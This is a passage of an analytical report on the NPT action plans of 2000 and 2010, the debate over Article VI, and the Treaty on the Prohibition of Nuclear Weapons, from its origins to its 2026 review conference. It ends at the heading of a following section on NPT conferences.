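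Better preparation would not have settled most of these disputes. Western governments feared that a cooperation committee would become a forum for attacking export controls, while several non-aligned states were reluctant to accept other measures without one. Both sides could explain their positions regularly at the meetings, but they had little reason to change them because they faced no deadline like the one NPT parties had in 1995.

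Verification did not return to the formal agenda until the 2022 review conference created a new Working Group. The BWC Working Group notes that the parties specified that this decision was "without prejudice" to the Ad Hoc Group's 1994 mandate. The Ad Hoc Group, which last met in August 2001, therefore still has formal instructions to negotiate.

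## The NPT action plans of 2000 and 2010 and what became of them

In 1995, NPT parties extended the treaty indefinitely and agreed on a short list of disarmament goals. At later review conferences they turned those goals into detailed programmes, with 13 practical steps in 2000 and 64 actions in 2010. They have not agreed on a replacement for either programme, so governments still judge the nuclear-weapon states by both. Those states have carried out few of the disarmament commitments in full and have openly abandoned some.

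### The bargain of May 2000

The 2000 conference had poor prospects. India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the US Senate had rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999, and American plans for missile defence alarmed Russia and China. *The 2000 NPT Review Conference* (Johnson, 2000) suggests that these poor prospects may have helped, because even the nuclear-weapon states feared that an open failure would benefit proliferators.

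Most of the pressure came from the New Agenda Coalition, formed in June 1998 by Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and Sweden. Above all, it demanded that the five nuclear-weapon states give an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. It also proposed practical steps, taken largely from a 1996 report by the Canberra Commission, an expert panel that Australia had convened.

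Clive Pearson of New Zealand chaired the negotiations on these steps. An early draft would have committed the five nuclear-weapon states to accelerated negotiations between 2000 and 2005, but they objected to much of it and the timetable was dropped. Japan, Australia and several NATO members then complained that the next version favoured the five too much. These countries had wanted target dates for the test ban and for a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons. By the end of the third week the talks had stalled.

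On Saturday 13 May the five nuclear-weapon states and the seven New Agenda countries began to meet privately, with a Norwegian diplomat as moderator. The United States apparently proposed the talks, to avoid another conference failing over disarmament. Within days the twelve had agreed on a good deal of the text, but some disputes remained. France and Russia resisted the undertaking to eliminate nuclear arsenals. France also disliked a commitment to bring all five nuclear-weapon states into the disarmament process, Russia did not want to discuss short-range weapons separately, and China wanted to delete the wording on transparency.

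Some allies of the five nuclear-weapon states were angry at being left out of the talks. The conference president, Abdallah Baali of Algeria, made the twelve negotiating states show everyone their unfinished draft and warned that they would have to explain any remaining deadlock the next day. Russia had arrived to applause for ratifying the test-ban treaty and did not want to be blamed if the conference failed, so it gave way on 18 May. France followed, and China accepted a day later.

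Russia had won agreement to mention "strategic stability" in the introduction to the steps, but a typing error left the phrase out and Russia accepted the text without it. The Coalition had also conceded a great deal, and its spokesman, Antonio de Icaza of Mexico, admitted he found the result too weak.

### The thirteen steps

The NPT Review Conference's *2000 NPT RevCon Final Document* (2000) lists the steps under Article VI. In shortened form, they are:

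1. Early ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.
2. No nuclear test explosions until that treaty is in force.
3. Negotiations on a fissile-material treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum that works by consensus, with the aim of finishing within five years.
4. A body in the same forum to deal with nuclear disarmament.
5. Irreversible reductions.
6. An unequivocal undertaking by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals totally.
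7. Entry into force of START II, a US-Russian treaty on long-range weapons, and conclusion of START III, while preserving and strengthening the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences.
8. Completion of a joint project by the United States, Russia and the IAEA to verify surplus weapons material.
9. Steps by all five nuclear-weapon states, including unilateral cuts, more transparency, fewer short-range weapons, lower alert levels and a smaller role for nuclear weapons in security policy.
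10. International verification of fissile material that the five no longer need for military purposes.
11. General and complete disarmament as the ultimate objective.
12. Regular reports by all parties.
13. Better methods for verifying disarmament.

Step 6 was the Coalition's main achievement. For decades, governments had usually described eliminating nuclear weapons as an "ultimate" goal, and France had tried to keep that word. The parties dropped it from the undertaking but set no date for elimination. The five-year target for the fissile-material treaty was the only deadline in the list. Many steps also contained an escape clause. For example, the five nuclear-weapon states were to join the process leading to elimination "as soon as appropriate", and to disarm in a way that "promotes international stability".

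### The 2005 breakdown

Disarming Conflict's *The NPT Review Conference IV* (2010) recounts that the George W. Bush administration repudiated the steps, which the Clinton administration had backed. Bush also opposed ratifying the test-ban treaty. Step 7 collapsed within about two years, when the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002 and Russia announced the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which had never entered into force.

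When the parties met in May 2005, they did not adopt an agenda until the tenth day. Non-aligned states, led by Egypt, wanted it to refer to the outcome of the 2000 conference. The United States refused, because it did not accept the thirteen steps as current commitments and wanted to concentrate on Iran and North Korea. The committees began substantive work only in the third of the four weeks, and the conference ended without an agreed text on any of the treaty's three pillars.

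Egypt and Iran shared the blame with the United States. Egypt had held out against compromise wording on the agenda, and Iran resisted criticism of its nuclear programme. But the American position did the most lasting damage to the steps. If a new government can disown what its predecessor accepted by consensus, other states have less reason to make concessions for the next consensus text.

The steps remained on paper, however, and governments that valued them could try to have them reaffirmed.

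### The device that saved the 2010 conference

By 2010 the United States again supported the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, and that April it signed the New START treaty with Russia. Even so, the NPT parties adopted a final document only at the last moment, on 28 May, according to the United Nations' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Adopts Outcome Document at Last Moment* (2010).

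The review of past conduct is often harder to agree on than the final document's plans for future action, because the parties have to state who has kept their promises. In 2010 they agreed only on the future actions and left the review to the conference president. His review runs to more than 100 paragraphs. A note at its head makes it "the responsibility of the President", according to the text reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

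This arrangement let the president record disagreements without resolving them. For example, he could write that "numerous States" held a certain view on withdrawal from the treaty, and no government had to endorse or defeat it. The disadvantage was that the parties never jointly stated how far they had carried out the 2000 steps, and they adopted a second programme without agreeing on what had gone wrong with the first.

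Christopher Ford, a former Bush administration official, was unimpressed, arguing in the New Paradigms Forum (2010) that reaching agreement is a success only if the text helps to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

### The 64 actions

The action plan, set out by the NPT Review Conference (2010), has three parts, followed by a separate section on the Middle East.

Actions 1 to 22 deal with disarmament. The five nuclear-weapon states again committed to reducing and ultimately eliminating all types of nuclear weapons, and the United States and Russia promised to seek New START's early entry into force. Other actions cover the test ban, fissile material, reporting, and assurances that nuclear weapons will not be used against states without them. Under Action 5, the five states were to engage with one another on seven subjects, including stockpile cuts, the role of nuclear weapons and the risk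 of accidental use. They were to report back in 2014.

Actions 23 to 46 deal with non-proliferation. Most urge states to do more of what they were already doing, such as accepting IAEA safeguards, controlling exports and guarding nuclear material. The remaining 18 actions deal with peaceful uses and cover technical cooperation, safety, training and liability for accidents. One has an unusually precise target, encouraging states to contribute towards an extra $100 million for IAEA activities over five years.

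The parties agreed that the UN Secretary-General and the treaty's three depositaries would convene a conference in 2012 on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction.

The parties also reaffirmed the "continued validity" of the thirteen steps. Taken literally, this included preserving the ABM Treaty, which had ended eight years earlier. Elsewhere they weakened the wording. In 2000 they had called for "concrete agreed measures" to lower the alert status of nuclear weapons. In 2010 they only asked the five nuclear-weapon states to "consider the legitimate interest" of other states in such measures. They also dropped the five-year target for the fissile-material negotiations. But they strengthened the wording on the test-ban treaty, which all five states now undertook to ratify.

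### Keeping score

The parties gave nobody the job of monitoring the plan. Two non-governmental organisations did it instead, both with Swiss support.

Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, assessed all 64 actions. Its report, *The NPT Action Plan* (Gandenberger, Irsten and Acheson, 2015), covers events between May 2010 and February 2015 and draws on public sources and the few replies received from governments. It rates each action with a traffic-light colour. Green means that states were making progress and carrying out the action, even if they had not completed it.

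| Part of the plan | Actions | Green (under way) | Yellow (limited progress) | Red (no concrete progress) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | 22 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Non-proliferation | 24 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Peaceful uses | 18 | 11 | 6 | 1 |

Half of the disarmament actions were rated red, compared with one in eight on non-proliferation and one in 18 on peaceful uses. The gap is real, but the counts probably exaggerate it. Gandenberger and colleagues acknowledge that the non-proliferation actions mainly ask states to "stay the course", which is easier than changing a military policy. A single deadlock could also hold up several disarmament actions. Actions 6, 7 and 15 all depended on the Conference on Disarmament agreeing on a programme of work, and a state outside the NPT opposed the most recent proposals. Reaching Critical Will also campaigned for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, so it had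 no reason to grade the five nuclear-weapon states leniently.

The James Martin Center, a research institute in California, was more cautious. *Implementation of the Conclusions and Recommendations for Follow-on Actions* (Mukhatzhanova, 2015) covered only the disarmament actions and the Middle East, partly because the action plan's other two parts were too vague to track. Mukhatzhanova broke each action into specific indicators. For Action 4, this let her record significant progress on New START itself but none on talks about a successor. She used descriptions such as "limited progress" instead of numerical scores, and marked disputed or worrying developments with red flags.

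The two studies used different methods but reached similar conclusions. Mukhatzhanova found very limited progress on disarmament overall, although reporting had improved. In 2014 the five nuclear-weapon states submitted national reports in a common format, but the headings were broad and much of the information was already public. The United States gave the size of its stockpile, while China described its security doctrine at length and gave no figures for its arsenal. The five states also spent much of their time together compiling a glossary of nuclear terms, which the action plan had not called for.

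The five nuclear-weapon states could answer that they had never promised to finish by 2015. In a joint statement in February 2015, they called the plan "a roadmap for long term action". Many other states rejected this reading but disagreed among themselves about how fast the five should have moved. Neither side could prove its case because the text set no deadlines.

### Where the commitments stand now

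By 2026 several commitments were further from completion than in 2010. The table draws partly on Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) and South Africa's statement to the 2026 conference.

| Commitment | In 2000 | In 2010 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban treaty | Early ratification | All five undertake to ratify | Not in force. Nine states are holding out, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
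| Fissile-material treaty | Negotiations at once, to finish within five years | Negotiations at once, with no finishing date | No negotiations |
| ABM Treaty | Preserve and strengthen | No separate action | Ended by US withdrawal in 2002 |
| Arsenal cuts | START II, START III and unilateral cuts | New START and further cuts to all types of weapon | New START expired in February, with no successor |
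| Role of nuclear weapons | Diminish it | Diminish it further | Larger in recent policy reviews, according to South Africa |
| Reporting | Regular reports by all parties | The same, plus a standard form for the five | Common form since 2014, but no agreed benchmarks |

The row on arsenals needs explanation, because large cuts did take place. Delegates in 2000 spoke of more than 35,000 nuclear weapons, and SIPRI estimated that there were about 12,200 in January 2025. But Gandenberger and colleagues found that most reductions in the first half of the 2010s came from dismantling warheads that were in storage or no longer operational, while all five states were modernising the weapons they kept.

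New START was the plan's clearest success. It entered into force in February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads under its counting rules, and provided for inspections. It expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without agreed limits on their arsenals for the first time since 1972. Russia has proposed that both sides respect the old limits for another year. The United States has proposed wider talks that would include China, but Kimball reports no negotiations among any of the nuclear-armed states.

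Unilateral cuts have been even easier to reverse. Britain announced in 2010 that it would reduce its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads, which counted as progress under Action 3. In 2021 it raised the ceiling to 260. It did not have to consult anyone, although all parties had committed in 2010 to the principle of irreversibility.

### What Article VI requires

Such reversals may be unlawful or only disappointing, depending partly on how one reads Article VI. The article requires parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament. Governments disagree about whether they must disarm or only try to negotiate, and about whether nuclear disarmament can wait for an agreement that covers all weapons.

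The International Court of Justice addressed both points in its July 1996 advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons. The judges agreed unanimously that states must both pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament. As Johnson explains, they also separated this duty from general disarmament. The New Agenda Coalition based its demand for an unequivocal undertaking on the opinion.

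An advisory opinion carries authority but does not bind states as a judgment would. The nuclear-weapon states also resisted endorsing it. In 2000 many delegations wanted the conference to adopt the Court's conclusion on disarmament, but the final document only "notes" the opinion.

The best-known critic of the Court's reading is Ford, who represented the United States on nuclear non-proliferation under Bush. *Debating Disarmament* (Ford 2007) describes the Court's comments as legally ill founded and too incoherent to serve as a test of compliance. It argues from the text and negotiating history that the treaty requires states only to pursue negotiations. *Ford Responds to David Lowry* (Ford 2010) concludes that Britain met this standard, citing a British foreign secretary's call in 2007 for new US-Russian talks.

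Ford has a point about the text. A government cannot conclude a treaty alone, and it would be odd to hold it in breach because its rivals refused reasonable terms. But if a state can comply just by calling for talks between other countries, as his reading allows, it is hard to see how any state could violate Article VI. Good faith must require more, such as a willingness to make and consider serious proposals.

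Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, argues in his 2011 book on interpreting the NPT that non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful use are equal purposes of the treaty, and that states exchanged commitments on all three. The nuclear powers' first drafts dealt only with non-proliferation, and the articles on peaceful use and disarmament were added after other states joined the negotiations. If he is right, Article VI, on disarmament, should not be interpreted so narrowly that it requires almost nothing.

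A review published by the Arms Control Association accepts this history of the drafts but criticises Joyner for choosing his facts selectively. Ford debated him at the Carnegie Endowment in September 2011. *Misinterpreting the NPT* (Ford 2011) calls Joyner's book the best legal case yet made for its position, but wrong on the main issues. Even if Joyner is right about the bargain, it does not follow that Article VI contains a deadline, since the negotiators could have written one and did not.

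The rule on subsequent agreements makes the documents of 2000 and 2010 relevant to this dispute, but most of the thirteen steps fit that rule poorly. The parties introduced them as "practical steps" to implement Article VI, and a promise to bring START II into force, for example, does not clarify the meaning of any word in the article.

Step 6 is different, because it describes nuclear disarmament as something "to which all States parties are committed under article VI", which reads as a statement about an existing obligation. De Icaza said at the time that the undertaking made explicit what had always been implicit. France's efforts to soften the wording suggest that governments took it seriously, and the parties repeated it by consensus in 2010. There are therefore good grounds to treat disarmament itself, and not just talks about it, as the goal of Article VI. But neither text says when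 the five must achieve it, so Step 6 does not turn a missed step into a breach.

No court has decided whether a nuclear-weapon state has violated Article VI. The Marshall Islands brought a case against Britain, but the International Court of Justice dismissed it in 2016 without ruling on the merits, because it found that the two states had no legal dispute when the case began.

South Africa, which helped negotiate both action plans, told the 2026 conference that the agreements of 1995, 2000 and 2010 remain the benchmarks for disarmament. It rejected any attempt to reinterpret them or attach conditions to them. It also asked for "clear and specific timelines", which those agreements mostly lack.

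### Why some commitments were easier to abandon

Many of the promises used vague verbs, which made it hard to show that a state had broken them. A state that has agreed to "consider" an interest or "address" a question can claim to have done so after a single meeting. Gandenberger and colleagues found this wording difficult to measure, and governments had chosen it deliberately as a compromise.

However, precise wording did not protect a commitment that a government no longer wanted. The United States used the ABM Treaty's withdrawal clause to leave, despite the promise to preserve the treaty. Because that promise named a specific treaty, it was obvious that the step had failed.

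Dates had a similar effect. The five nuclear-weapon states reported in 2014, as Action 5 required, though their reports contained little detail. By contrast, the 2000 plan set a five-year target for a fissile-material treaty and named a forum to negotiate it, but the forum could not begin work without consensus, so the deadline passed without any state having to break a promise of its own. The conference on the Middle East planned for 2012 had named conveners, who appointed a facilitator and secured Finland as host. They postponed it because the states of the region had not agreed on terms, and Egypt walked out of an NPT meeting in protest in 2013.

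Having an organisation that already had the staff and authority to carry out a task helped more. Under Action 14, the parties encouraged the commission preparing for the test-ban treaty to complete its global network for detecting explosions. The commission kept building it even though the treaty was not in force. New START also worked while it lasted, because two named states had accepted legal limits and could inspect each other.

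The hardest commitments required a nuclear-weapon state to give up an option it still valued. A monitoring body could have shown sooner that the five nuclear-weapon states were falling behind, so that other governments did not have to rely on campaigners and academics for the evidence, but it could not have made the US Senate ratify the test ban. Deadlines and clear verbs would probably have mattered most for the smaller commitments, such as publishing warhead numbers, which governments may have delayed mainly because nobody had asked for an answer by a particular day.

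## From humanitarian conferences to the nuclear ban treaty, 2010 to 2026

In the NPT final document of 2010, the parties expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". That sentence had more effect than most of the 64 actions in the document's action plan. Over the next seven years, governments that were losing patience with the plan built on the sentence to hold three conferences, set up a UN working group and negotiate the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which bans the weapons outright. No state had a veto in the negotiations, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

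### From a sentence to a pledge

Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross had pressed for the wording. The wording assigned no task and set no deadline, so the nuclear-weapon states could accept it without giving up much. But it gave other governments agreed language to repeat. In May 2012 Switzerland read a statement on the subject for 16 states at an NPT preparatory meeting, and by the 2015 review conference Austria spoke for 159.

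Norway hosted the first conference on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons in Oslo in March 2013, and 127 states attended. They heard mainly from doctors, scientists and relief agencies rather than from military strategists. The Norwegian chair concluded that no state or international body could adequately help the survivors of a nuclear detonation.

Campaigners still rely on this kind of evidence. IPPNW (2026), an international doctors' organisation, told diplomats that the atomic bomb destroyed 42 of Hiroshima's 45 hospitals, and that a war fought with a fraction of today's nuclear weapons would leave more than 95% of Finland's people without adequate nutrition within two years. The estimate for Finland is much less certain than the hospital count, because it depends on how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, which scientists dispute.

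The five nuclear-weapon states jointly decided to stay away from the Oslo conference, saying it would distract from practical steps. In February 2014, 146 states met in Nayarit, Mexico, where the Mexican chair said the time had come to work towards a legally binding instrument. The United States and Britain were among the 158 states at the third conference, in Vienna that December.

At the end of the Vienna meeting, Austria issued a pledge in its own name to seek "effective measures to fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons. The gap was that treaties banned biological and chemical weapons outright but not nuclear ones. Austria took the phrase "effective measures" from Article VI, which let it present a ban as a way of carrying out the NPT. By the time the 2015 NPT conference failed, over 100 states had endorsed the text, which had been renamed the Humanitarian Pledge.

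### A forum that could vote

Supporters of a ban took it to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote, rather than to an NPT conference or the Conference on Disarmament, which both work by consensus. They had a precedent from 1996, when India blocked the test-ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament and Australia took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three. That treaty is still not in force because its negotiators required ratification by 44 named states.

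In December 2015 the Assembly created a working group, open to all states, to discuss legal measures for disarmament. The nuclear-weapon states had wanted any such group to work by consensus, and no nuclear-armed state took part. Many of their allies attended the 2016 sessions in Geneva and argued for gradual steps. When the group was about to finish its report in August, Australia asked for a vote. The majority recommended that the Assembly convene negotiations on a ban in 2017.

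| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Working group recommends negotiations | 68 | 22 | 13 |
| October 2016 | Assembly's disarmament committee approves them | 123 | 38 | 16 |
| December 2016 | General Assembly gives the mandate | 113 | 35 | 13 |
| July 2017 | Negotiating conference adopts the treaty | 122 | 1 | 1 |

Before the October vote, the United States sent its NATO allies a paper urging them to vote against the proposal rather than abstain, and to stay out of any talks that followed. Nearly all of them complied. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted against the proposal, China, India and Pakistan abstained, and North Korea voted in favour. None of the nine joined the negotiations.

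Votes against fell from 35 to one because opponents did not attend, so the final tally of 122 to 1 overstates how widely governments agreed. The Netherlands cast the only vote against. It was the only NATO member to take part, and it did so because its parliament had insisted. Singapore abstained.

A nuclear-weapon state can protect itself by attending an NPT conference, because its objection can block the final document. At the 2017 ban treaty negotiations, it could have argued for changes to the text but not blocked it, and its presence would have made the treaty look more legitimate. The states that stayed away gave up their influence over the wording to strengthen their claim that the treaty had nothing to do with them.

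The majority could proceed without them because a treaty binds only the states that join it. The negotiators also allowed any 50 ratifications to bring the treaty into force, so that no particular state could delay it. Honduras supplied the fiftieth on 24 October 2020, and the treaty took effect 90 days later, on 22 January 2021. Some advocates of a treaty on autonomous weapons have since proposed a similar change of forum.

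### What joining would involve

Article 1, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), forbids parties to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It also forbids them to host another state's weapons or to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty prohibits. The treaty allows no reservations. Analysts believe that five European countries host American bombs, which would have to be removed if those countries joined the treaty.

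A nuclear-armed state can disarm before it joins or join with its weapons and then destroy them. If Britain chose the second route, for example, it would have to follow these steps:

1. It takes its warheads out of operational service immediately.
2. Within 60 days, it submits a legally binding plan, with dates, for eliminating its weapons programme irreversibly.
3. It negotiates the plan with an international authority, and the next meeting of parties decides whether to approve it.
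4. It destroys the weapons by the deadline that the parties set in 2022, which is ten years with a possible extension of up to five.
5. It accepts IAEA safeguards strong enough to show that it has no undeclared nuclear material, and declares that it has finished.

The authority in the third step does not yet exist. If a nuclear-armed state joined before the parties had designated one, the UN Secretary-General would have to call an extraordinary meeting to decide what to do. The negotiators could hardly have settled how to inspect the dismantling of British or Russian warheads without help from the states that knew how they were built.

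The treaty also requires parties to help people under their jurisdiction who are affected by nuclear use or testing, and to clean up contaminated land. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons, and Kiribati, where Britain and the United States did, have both joined the treaty.

### How the parties can adjust it

The TPNW is easier to adjust regularly than the NPT or the BWC. Its parties meet every two years and may "take decisions" on how to apply the treaty and on further disarmament measures, including additional protocols. BWC parties lack this power at most of their annual meetings. TPNW parties can also hold an extraordinary meeting if one-third of them support a request for one. The first review conference was due five years after entry into force, with later ones every six years.

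Any party may propose an amendment. With 75 parties, 38 would have to support considering it, 50 would have to vote for it, and 38 would have to ratify it before it took effect. No state has a veto, but, as under the NPT, the amendment would bind only the parties that ratified it. Absences would also count against it. The Arms Control Association counted 55 parties at the March 2025 meeting, where an amendment would have needed about 49 votes.

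The parties have relied on decisions instead. At their first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022, they set the deadlines for destroying weapons and adopted a plan of 50 actions. The plan, which Kawasaki (2026) summarises in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*, covers subjects including attracting new members, helping victims and verifying disarmament. They also created a Scientific Advisory Group, which reports on nuclear risks, the effects of nuclear weapons and technical questions about disarmament.

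TPNW parties created a scientific advisory group in a single meeting, after BWC parties had discussed a scientific panel for two decades without creating one. The TPNW parties probably agreed faster because none of them had a weapons programme or a large industry that scientific advice might threaten. The group can only advise. In March 2025 the parties agreed on a process for reviewing its mandate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *TPNW Meeting of States Parties sets out the next phase of work*.

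### The first review conference

The conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026 under Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa. According to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), the parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. A majority could have overruled objectors, but the parties already agreed on the main issue, that nuclear weapons should be illegal for everyone.

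The declaration rejects "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", as quoted in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). The parties also promised to stigmatise possession of nuclear weapons by any state and to keep talking to the nine nuclear-armed states, according to ABC Color's *Los países del tratado antinuclear ofrecen diálogo a las potencias* (2026). These aims conflict to some extent, since a government is less likely to attend a meeting held partly to stigmatise it.

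The most practical decision created a voluntary, UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear explosions with offers of help. The parties did not agree to set up an international trust fund, which would have provided steadier money. They created a special committee to work on the fund before their next meeting, which Indonesia will chair in New York in November 2028, according to Jiji Press's *核禁条約、再検討会議が閉幕* (2026).

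The fund is difficult partly because the states that carried out the more than 2,000 nuclear tests are all outside the treaty. Under Article 7, a party that has used or tested nuclear weapons has a responsibility to help the parties it has affected. Since those states are not parties, the cost would fall on volunteers, many of them developing countries.

Attendance at the 2026 conference is hard to compare with attendance at earlier meetings. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report, gives 75 parties, 26 states that have signed but not ratified, and 46 observers, for a total of almost 150. Signatories also count as observers under the treaty, so the 46 may include some of the 26. The March 2025 meeting had 31 observer states, which suggests that interest has grown. However, neither Japan nor any NATO member observed the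 2026 conference.

### The case for the treaty

Supporters point out that Article VI of the NPT applies to every party, so they see the states that negotiated in 2017 as carrying out a duty that the boycotting states neglected. The negotiators also concluded a treaty, as the International Court of Justice had called for in its 1996 opinion. It was the first global treaty on nuclear disarmament since the 1996 test ban.

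They also argue that a ban can change behaviour before every important state accepts it. They most often cite the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, after which legal trade in the mines almost stopped even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. In their view, if investors, voters and soldiers come to see nuclear weapons as illegitimate, governments will find the weapons harder to finance and justify.

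South Africa, which gave up its own bombs, calls the TPNW the highest non-proliferation standard a state can accept (quoted in Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *South Africa*). A party to the TPNW gives up nuclear weapons in all circumstances and any role in an ally's nuclear plans, which the NPT does not clearly require. Supporters therefore say the TPNW complements the NPT.

These arguments rest on a judgement about risk. At the opening of the review conference, Mabhongo said it was not credible that states could keep nuclear weapons for ever without their being used, deliberately or by accident (allAfrica, *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'*, 2026). If he is right, waiting until the nuclear-armed states feel safe enough to disarm is itself dangerous.

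### The case against it

In July 2017 the United States, Britain and France answered that a ban that ignored the reasons for deterrence could not eliminate "a single nuclear weapon". They believed deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years. On this view, a state that feared invasion by a nuclear-armed neighbour would be less safe if its protector disarmed and the neighbour did not.

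The pressure is also uneven. Campaigners can lobby parliaments, pension funds and newspapers in Britain or Germany, but have little chance of doing so in Russia, China or North Korea. If stigma worked only in democracies, it would weaken one side's deterrent and leave the other's intact. The treaty's wording does apply the same rule to everyone, as supporters reply, but the pressure to accept that rule is still uneven.

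Critics also say that the TPNW's verification is inadequate. Article 3 requires non-nuclear states to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, but it does not require all of them to accept the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look more widely for undeclared nuclear work. This was a missed opportunity, though the NPT does not require the Additional Protocol either, and the TPNW forbids its parties to drop any safeguards they had when it entered into force. The objection is stronger for nuclear-armed states, because the treaty leaves inspection of their disarmament almost entirely to an authority that nobody has created.

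Opponents charge that the TPNW divides the NPT's parties, partly because its Article 18 preserves obligations under earlier treaties only where they are "consistent" with the new one. They feared that governments would treat the ban as superior to the NPT, or even leave the NPT for it. The negotiators tried to prevent this by describing the NPT in the preamble as the cornerstone of the disarmament regime.

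Each side is partly right about Article VI. The states that negotiated the TPNW met their own obligation under the article by pursuing talks in good faith and inviting all states. They could not fulfil the obligation of the five nuclear-weapon states or decide for them what Article VI means. A subsequent agreement on the NPT's meaning needs the support of all its parties, and the three Western nuclear-weapon states said in 2017 that they would not accept any claim that the ban contributed to customary law.

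### Evidence on money, allies and the NPT

Some investors did respond. In January 2018 ABP, the Dutch public employees' pension fund, announced that it would sell its holdings in nuclear weapons makers. One of its tests for excluding a product was whether a global treaty aimed to eliminate it. But several European investors have relaxed their limits on defence companies since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. No nuclear-armed state appears to have had to delay a weapon because its contractors could not raise money.

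The ban treaty has not changed the policy of any government that relies on American nuclear protection, and NATO members have tended to move away from it. Germany, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands sent observers to the treaty's meeting in 2022, but no NATO member did so in 2025 or 2026. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017, decided in 2019 not to sign it and joined NATO in 2024. IALANA (2026), a lawyers' group that opposes nuclear weapons, reports that Germany told the 2026 NPT conference it had to concentrate on strengthening deterrence and defence within NATO and the EU.

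Japan's foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, said his country was absent because progress required the involvement of nuclear-armed states, according to News On Japan's *Japan Declines to Attend Nuclear Disarmament Conference as Observer* (2026). The mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and several opposition politicians still attended.

The Philippines and Thailand, which are treaty allies of the United States, and Kazakhstan, an ally of Russia, have all joined the ban treaty, so a military alliance does not in itself prevent a state from joining. These three do not plan their defence around an ally's nuclear weapons in the way that NATO members do. A government that does would have to change its defence policy to join, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine made that much less attractive.

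States are also joining the treaty more slowly. Nine ratified it in 2022, but only six joined over the next three years. Brazil, which helped lead the campaign for disarmament steps at the 2000 NPT conference, signed the treaty in 2017 but has not ratified it.

The evidence on norms is more favourable to the TPNW, though it is hard to tell how much the treaty contributed. In Vienna in June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, TPNW parties condemned "any and all nuclear threats", explicit or implicit, according to the *Vienna Declaration and Action Plan* published by ICAN, a coalition that campaigned for the treaty. That November the leaders of the G20, including the United States, China and Russia, called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The Vienna declaration may have supplied language for the G20 statement, but fear of what Russia might do in Ukraine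 would have been reason enough to make it.

ICAN's head, Melissa Parke, made a similar claim about the 2026 conference, noting that Britain had just opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans and that France had expanded its compensation law for test victims. The timing suggests a connection, but veterans and islanders had campaigned for both measures for decades before the treaty existed.

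The TPNW has divided NPT members less than its opponents feared. No party has left the NPT for the TPNW. TPNW members now speak as a group at NPT meetings, as the speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee* shows. The last draft at the 2026 review conference still mentioned the TPNW, and that draft failed because of a dispute over Iran. Do Hung Viet, who presided over that conference, spoke as Viet Nam's ambassador at the TPNW conference six months later, and VietnamPlus reports that he called for more states to join the treaty.

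The ban has not made the nuclear-weapon states more willing to compromise either. Inter Press Service reported that delegations at the 2026 NPT conference rarely acknowledged the TPNW, and that the final draft referred to it but did not take up its disarmament requirements.

### What the change of forum gained and cost

Majority voting let the supporters adopt the treaty less than seven months after receiving their mandate, in about four weeks of meetings. It let them write clear prohibitions, with none of the escape clauses that weakened the NPT steps of 2000. They also gained a series of meetings that a nuclear-armed state cannot halt.

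Human control of nuclear weapons came up at both review conferences of 2026. The first NPT draft mentioned it, but the United Nations records that the fourth draft no longer did, and the parties adopted neither. In December the TPNW parties warned about artificial intelligence in nuclear command systems and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. None of the TPNW parties has such a system, so they could easily agree on this call but cannot carry it out themselves.

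The main drawback was therefore that the states whose conduct the treaty is meant to change stayed out of it. Their absence mattered less because they were not disarming through the consensus forums either. By 2017 the Conference on Disarmament had been deadlocked for two decades, and the NPT parties had failed to agree in 2015. The treaty's supporters also kept their seats in both forums, so they could still take part if the nuclear-weapon states offered serious talks.

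The treaty's negotiators lost more on technical detail by working without Russia and the United States. Russian or American negotiators would have weakened the prohibitions, but they might also have forced the conference to work out how inspectors could confirm that a warhead was real without learning its design. The TPNW's parties are now studying such problems with their scientific advisers, but without access to any warheads.

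## Three NPT conferences without agreement, 2015 to 2026

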